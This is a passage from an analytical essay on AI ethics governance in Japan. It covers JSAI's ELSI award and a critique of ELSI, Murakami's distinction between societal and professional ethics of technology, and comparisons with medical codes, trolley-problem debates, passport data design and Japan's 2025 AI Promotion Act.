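Takeda announced the AI ELSI Award at the end of the 2019 session, and the committee named the first winners that November in two categories, Perspective and Practice. JSAI wanted the award to recognise activities in society at large as well as academic work. A second round followed in 2022, and applications for a third opened in January 2025. The committee's report on the third selection is dated 29 May 2026, but the University of Tokyo's *Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor Koichi Hori* (2025) states that the three received the award in its special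 category on 29 May 2025. If they won in the third round, as the opening date suggests, the committee either reported a year late or misdated its report. Hori had been a member of the committee when it wrote the Guidelines.

The committee also announced a session at JSAI's joint workshop in November 2025, and on 13 June 2026 it posted proposals marking the society's 40th anniversary. It is therefore still active, though it does public work less often than it did before the pandemic.

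### The criticism of ELSI in Japan

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) strongly criticizes the tradition to which the committee belongs. It draws on government documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviews with three experts who had helped to write national principles. The paper argues that ELSI, the main method of AI ethics in Japan, complements the state's utopian picture of a high-tech future and conceals "a deeply conservative approach" that reproduces inequality and discrimination. It also argues that ELSI treats ethics as something to add once a technology has advanced, without any means of putting ethics into practice.

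The author mainly criticizes the state but begins with JSAI, whose committee helped set the agenda for a government panel and shared several experts with it. The author reports that Ema successfully lobbied the society to create the committee amid the backlash over the cover. This link, which Matsuo's explanations omit, strengthens the common account of the committee's founding. Yet the Guidelines did not mention sexism. In the author's view, JSAI treated the affair as a failure to communicate with the public, even though the critics had a legitimate complaint about its members' attitudes.

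The later events partly answer this criticism. The fairness statement used discrimination against women as its main example, and the 2021 symposium discussed women's careers in so much detail that it is hard to call it concealment. Ema's remark about structurally unfair organisations, made from the committee's platform, is close to the critic's position.

The complaint about practice holds up better. In the statement, the three groups committed to research and dialogue but created no way to examine an unfair system. When participants asked for targets in 2021, Takeda could point only to a prize that the committee already gave. Even the diagnosis of a communication problem has some later support, because Takeda stressed the need to clear up misunderstandings about machine learning when greeting the audience at the 2020 symposium. A learned society with no hidden conservative programme would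 probably leave much the same record if it could organise a discussion much more easily than it could change its members' institutions.

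## Murakami on what researchers' codes can and cannot achieve

Murakami distinguishes the rules that researchers make for themselves from the work of preparing society, and eventually the law, for a new technology. This distinction helps explain why a learned society can hold a discussion more easily than it can change an institution.

In *Trends in Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Murakami (2018) summarised the guidelines and ethical issues of AI research communities and gave a short list of the theories behind them. A later review, *AI 倫理指針の動向とパーソナル AI エージェント*, lists JSAI's Guidelines and the Asilomar AI Principles, both from 2017, among often-cited AI ethics documents.

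Murakami drew the distinction in a lecture at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology in autumn 2023. The slides are terse, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning. They begin with questions from an open day at Tohoku University in 2016: whether people can delegate moral judgement to AI, what a moral AI would be, and whether AI can be an agent at all. JSAI's Article 9 raises much the same questions. The rest of the slides deal with people and institutions and hardly mention the machine's own morality.

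### Two kinds of ethics

The ethics of technology (科学技術の倫理) deals with the friction that arises when society starts to use what scientists and engineers have made. For Murakami it is the stage before legislation, when people describe the social problems a technology raises and formulate norms. Legal scholars and practitioners then discuss whether existing law can handle these problems. Where it cannot, they make new law that takes the norms into account.

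Two cases elsewhere in the lecture fit these steps, though Murakami did not present them that way. In 2019, existing law was enough to fine a Swedish school for using facial recognition. The pupils' consent did not make the practice lawful under the EU's data protection regulation, because the school had too much power over them. The same year, San Francisco needed a new rule to ban facial recognition on public security cameras.

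Japan went through something similar before it passed an AI law in 2025. Fujii, Tsunoda and colleagues (2024) examined risks such as copyright infringement, loss of privacy and misinformation in a law-firm newsletter, *AIのリスクと国内法令の適用関係*, and found that various Japanese laws could already apply to them. A Cabinet Office study group was meanwhile considering new rules. At least one of its members, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, had also sat on the government council on principles for a human-centred AI society, as he noted in *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (平野, 2025) when introducing a talk on the bill.

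The ethics of technologists (科学技術者の倫理) is narrower. It consists of norms for conducting research and development ethically, and it overlaps with business ethics and with professional ethics, which lets people in a specialised society entrust work to one another. The research and development community has to write norms for governing itself and then make them work. Murakami added that e-learning material from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science covers most of this, which suggests that much of what goes into a researchers' code is already in an online course.

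Murakami did not mention JSAI in the lecture, but its Guidelines belong mainly to the ethics of technologists, much as Ema placed them under research ethics in 2017. If that is right, some critics of the Guidelines expect too much of them. A code can set rules for how members handle personal data or describe the limits of their systems, but a society of AI researchers has no authority to decide for a city whether the police may scan faces in the street, even with a much stricter code.

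### The comparison with medicine

A code might still fail at the narrower task. Murakami tested this by comparing informatics with medicine. Society entrusts some work to people with special knowledge and skills, who must know what their position allows them to do. The standard example is physicians, whose codes go back to the Hippocratic oath, to which Tsuchiya had also compared JSAI's draft. A physician who breaks the code faces expulsion from the medical association and, in some cases, loss of their licence. Murakami concluded that professional ethics is not fully in place in informatics, although the field probably has an enormous effect on society. She called for prompt legislation.

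In the preamble to its Guidelines, JSAI describes AI researchers as people engaged in a highly specialised profession. They have the expertise of a profession, but their work requires no licence. The Guidelines include no sanctions, and even if JSAI expelled members for misconduct, they could go on building AI. This last point goes a step beyond what Murakami wrote, but it follows from the comparison, and it means that stricter wording would have helped less than critics of the Guidelines might hope.

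The comparison is imperfect. A medical licence belongs to a person who treats patients, but dozens of people may build an AI system and a different organisation may decide how to use it. It is not obvious which of them should need a licence, and Murakami did not propose one.

Medical researchers also neglect some rules. Murakami cited a systematic review in *JAMA Network Open* of randomised clinical trials of machine learning in health care. By her summary, most of the trials did not adhere to CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting such trials. A badly reported trial may still be well run, so this is not evidence of misconduct, but it suggests that researchers can fail to follow a guideline even in a field with licences and a long ethical tradition.

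Part of the reason may be that newcomers do not know the rules. In *AI研究開発と研究倫理の諸課題*, a report for a health ministry research programme, Yamamoto (fiscal 2020) expected many people developing medical AI to be unfamiliar with the established principles of medical research. Yamamoto thought those principles still applied and medical AI needed no special new ones, though some older procedures might fit AI badly and hold it back. On this view, the first remedy is teaching, which a learned society can provide without waiting for legislation.

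Some sanctions do not depend on a licence or a law. Murakami gave an example in which reviewers or editors rejected a data science paper on the grounds that the researchers had exploited labour and violated human rights by underpaying the online workers who produced the data. She also cited June 2022 guidance from Springer Nature's editors, which asked authors to consider possible harm in all research that concerns human groups, including groups whose members do not take part in the study. For many academics a rejection is a serious penalty, and a journal can impose one much faster than a legislature can act.

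These examples weaken, but do not remove, the case that informatics needs legislation before it can discipline anyone. A journal has power only over people who want to publish there, and a company can use a harmful system without publishing anything. The rejection also came after the workers had done the underpaid work. So a research community can enforce norms about research fairly well if it controls something researchers want, such as publication, but it has much less control over products.

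### The trolley problem and the German Ethics Council

Murakami's strongest claim in the lecture is that people must not try to solve certain problems technically. Her main example is the trolley problem, where diverting the runaway vehicle would kill fewer people.

Murakami set out three accounts of a good act. For a utilitarian, it is the act whose consequences make as many of those affected as happy as possible. For a deontologist, it is the act that fulfils a duty, and for a virtue ethicist, it is the act that suits a virtuous person. She reads the trolley problem as an illustration of why it is inappropriate to make a utilitarian judgement with a single payoff function. An engineer who asks which payoff function a driverless car should use is therefore assuming that a single function is appropriate. A utilitarian would dispute this reading and say that the trolley should be diverted.

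The Moral Machine, a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in such situations. Murakami showed it at a meeting of IEICE's technology and ethics committee in Fukui in November 2016. In 2023 she objected that it collected data for training systems on the basis of people's personal attributes, and that the choices put a mental burden on participants. She wrote that the project therefore needed ethical review in advance, but did not say whether it had received one. She also thought that its makers had misunderstood the philosophy, because the point of the problem is that one cannot choose, which makes it meaningless to set as a task.

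The last objection is probably too strong. Researchers can learn something from how people answer an impossible question, just as they can from answers to a loaded one. But treating the answers as instructions for a car is a mistake, because a majority's preference for saving one kind of person does not give anybody the right to sacrifice another.

Murakami preferred the approach of the German Ethics Council, which has its own statute. The council analyses how research and development affect individuals and society, and makes recommendations to the government and parliament. By her account it has 26 members, among them philosophers, Catholic and Jewish religious figures, physicians and life scientists. She summarised its basic policy as putting the legal order above the greatest collective benefit. The state should not make laws that people cannot obey, because people would then lose trust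 in law. It should prepare institutions and working rules beforehand, so that nobody on the spot has to make an ethically impossible choice. Her examples of such choices were the trolley problem and the allocation of ECMO, machines that add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body.

This works better for roads than for hospitals. Engineers can design many road dilemmas away, as Nakagawa had noted in 2019. If ten patients need a machine and there are only six, a rule written in advance spares the physician from deciding alone at the bedside, but four patients still go without. It is an improvement that somebody has made the choice earlier and with more time, though most of the dilemma remains.

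Saying that a problem *cannot* be solved technically is also different from saying that nobody *should* try, and Murakami said both. Her warning about a "new totalitarianism" comes close to a better reason for the prohibition. She used the term for AI and data science that pursue only the greatest benefit for the whole and violate individual rights in doing so. An engineer who optimises for total benefit has decided whose rights may be overridden, which is a matter for law.

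Her examples of facial recognition show how a technical success can make things worse. American systems, she explained, had learned mostly from pictures of white men and made more errors with everyone else. More varied data can reduce such errors. But Chinese systems, trained on many Asian faces, became accurate enough to distinguish ethnic groups, and the authorities used them in a policy of assimilation.

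Murakami also pointed to European rules against using attributes such as sex and ethnicity as criteria for decisions, including in self-driving cars. She doubted that any technique could remove society's prejudices from large datasets, and said Europe had therefore banned the problematic data for the time being. In 2020 Kamishima pointed out that a system may need the sensitive information to correct its own bias, which is a serious problem for this solution. A ban makes good sense for deciding whom a self-driving car should hit, but less sense when a bank is checking whether its loans discriminate.

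### Names that passports cannot record

Murakami used immigration records to show how discrimination can enter a system when someone designs a form, before anyone has collected any data. Many more engineers will design forms than will program a car to choose between pedestrians.

Some Japanese people use a name other than their registered one, such as their surname from before marriage, and their passports can show this other name in brackets. Other countries' specifications for passport data do not allow for brackets, so these travellers have problems. Similarly, Japan's vaccination certificate app could handle these names on certificates for use in Japan but not on those for use abroad. People from countries that do not limit the length of names may also find that theirs do not fit on an entry form.

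Murakami's cases suggest a division between repairs that programmers can make and those that need governments, though she did not draw it herself. A programmer can lengthen a field or make the app accept a second name. Getting every border authority to recognise brackets requires governments to agree on what a passport contains. Governments also decide which names count as official. Similarly, a developer can add a third sex marker to a menu in minutes, but it is of little use until a state issues documents that carry it. Murakami counted at least 15 countries that had put an X on passports, including the United States from October 2021. She thought that the data fields needed revision and that cost was no longer a reasonable excuse for doing nothing.

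Murakami thinks the engineer who cannot fix the passport still has some responsibility. Data design and collection can carry existing discrimination in social institutions into a new system and strengthen it. The institution may have to fix the problem, but technical experts need to be aware that they are taking part in it.

This fits awkwardly with another part of the lecture, where Murakami offered the doctrine of double effect as a practical compromise for people facing a trolley problem. Under this doctrine, they are responsible for the consequences they intend, but not for side effects they merely foresee. Nobody designs a form in order to exclude people with long names, so the designer would be blameless. Perhaps the two positions can be reconciled if the excuse applies only to people who had no time to choose. It would then cover a border officer with a queue and a rigid form, but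 not the designer, who could have asked in advance what names look like in other countries.

The passport case also doesn't fit neatly into either of Murakami's two kinds of ethics. The ethics of design, a category used by Kiyotaka Naoe of Tohoku University, suits it better. In *人間中心のAI社会とは*, Naoe separates this from engineers' professional duties, such as honesty and confidentiality, because designers also affect people through the things those people use. An engineer could respect confidentiality and still build a form that excludes people.

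Awareness alone would change little, but a researchers' code could help by requiring engineers to report such a fault to the institution that can correct it. JSAI's Article 7 already includes a duty to warn of dangers, which members could read as covering such reports.

### Whether law can do better

Murakami wanted legislation quickly, but she placed it last in her sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, policymakers have usually tried to control technologies such as nuclear power, cars and plastics only after some damage. But a hurried law may be impossible to obey, a problem she admired the Germans for avoiding. Lawmakers can also retreat from strict rules. Murakami noted that after the first American bans on facial recognition, the trend was towards partial restrictions.

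webあかし's *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義* (2026), an essay on constitutional principles for digital society, offers a way round the problem of timing. If nobody can predict a technology's harms well enough to regulate them in advance, the law could require developers to look for possible problems early and to use the results in their research. Takeda had suggested something close to this in 2017, as a duty that researchers might one day have. Such a law would connect Murakami's two kinds of ethics, because it would leave the examination to technologists but make it compulsory. The essay also contains a warning that ELSI research without a clear role can become a way of evading responsibility.

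Japan's AI Promotion Act took effect on 4 June 2025, less than two years after Murakami's lecture. Nakayama (2025), in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, describes its purpose as responding to concerns about AI's risks and promoting its development and use. It is doubtful that this is the legislation Murakami wanted. The Act does not make AI development a licensed profession, so the contrast with physicians remains. Its purpose also combines protection with promotion, while the German policy she praised ranks the legal order above collective benefit. The government could still build more specific rules on the Act, but roads, hospitals and borders would each need their own.

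Engineers' organisations have meanwhile continued to work on ethics. In August 2025 the Engineering Academy of Japan published the results of a project on a new engineering ethics and how to teach it. That December the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies held a symposium on the ethics of AI agents, where Takeda spoke about relations between people and AI. Neither body seems to have thought the Act made self-government unnecessary.

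More recently, Murakami has studied public attitudes to AI. With Urahigashi, Hinode and colleagues (2024), she presented *Questions and Public Responses related to Social Acceptance of AI* at JSAI's annual conference. The study used "asynchronous philosophy cafés", where visitors could drop in at any time of day and leave their opinions. Whether people thought AI could be conscious made no significant difference to their attitudes to AI replacing jobs. Murakami also supervised a doctoral project on AI in criminal justice by 浦東 (fiscal 2025), who reported that people's acceptance of AI in court depended on factors such as the kind of case, fairness and the possibility of dialogue.

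Both studies belong to the first stage of Murakami's ethics of technology, in which someone has to identify social problems before lawyers can address them. Neither revises what she said about codes in 2023.
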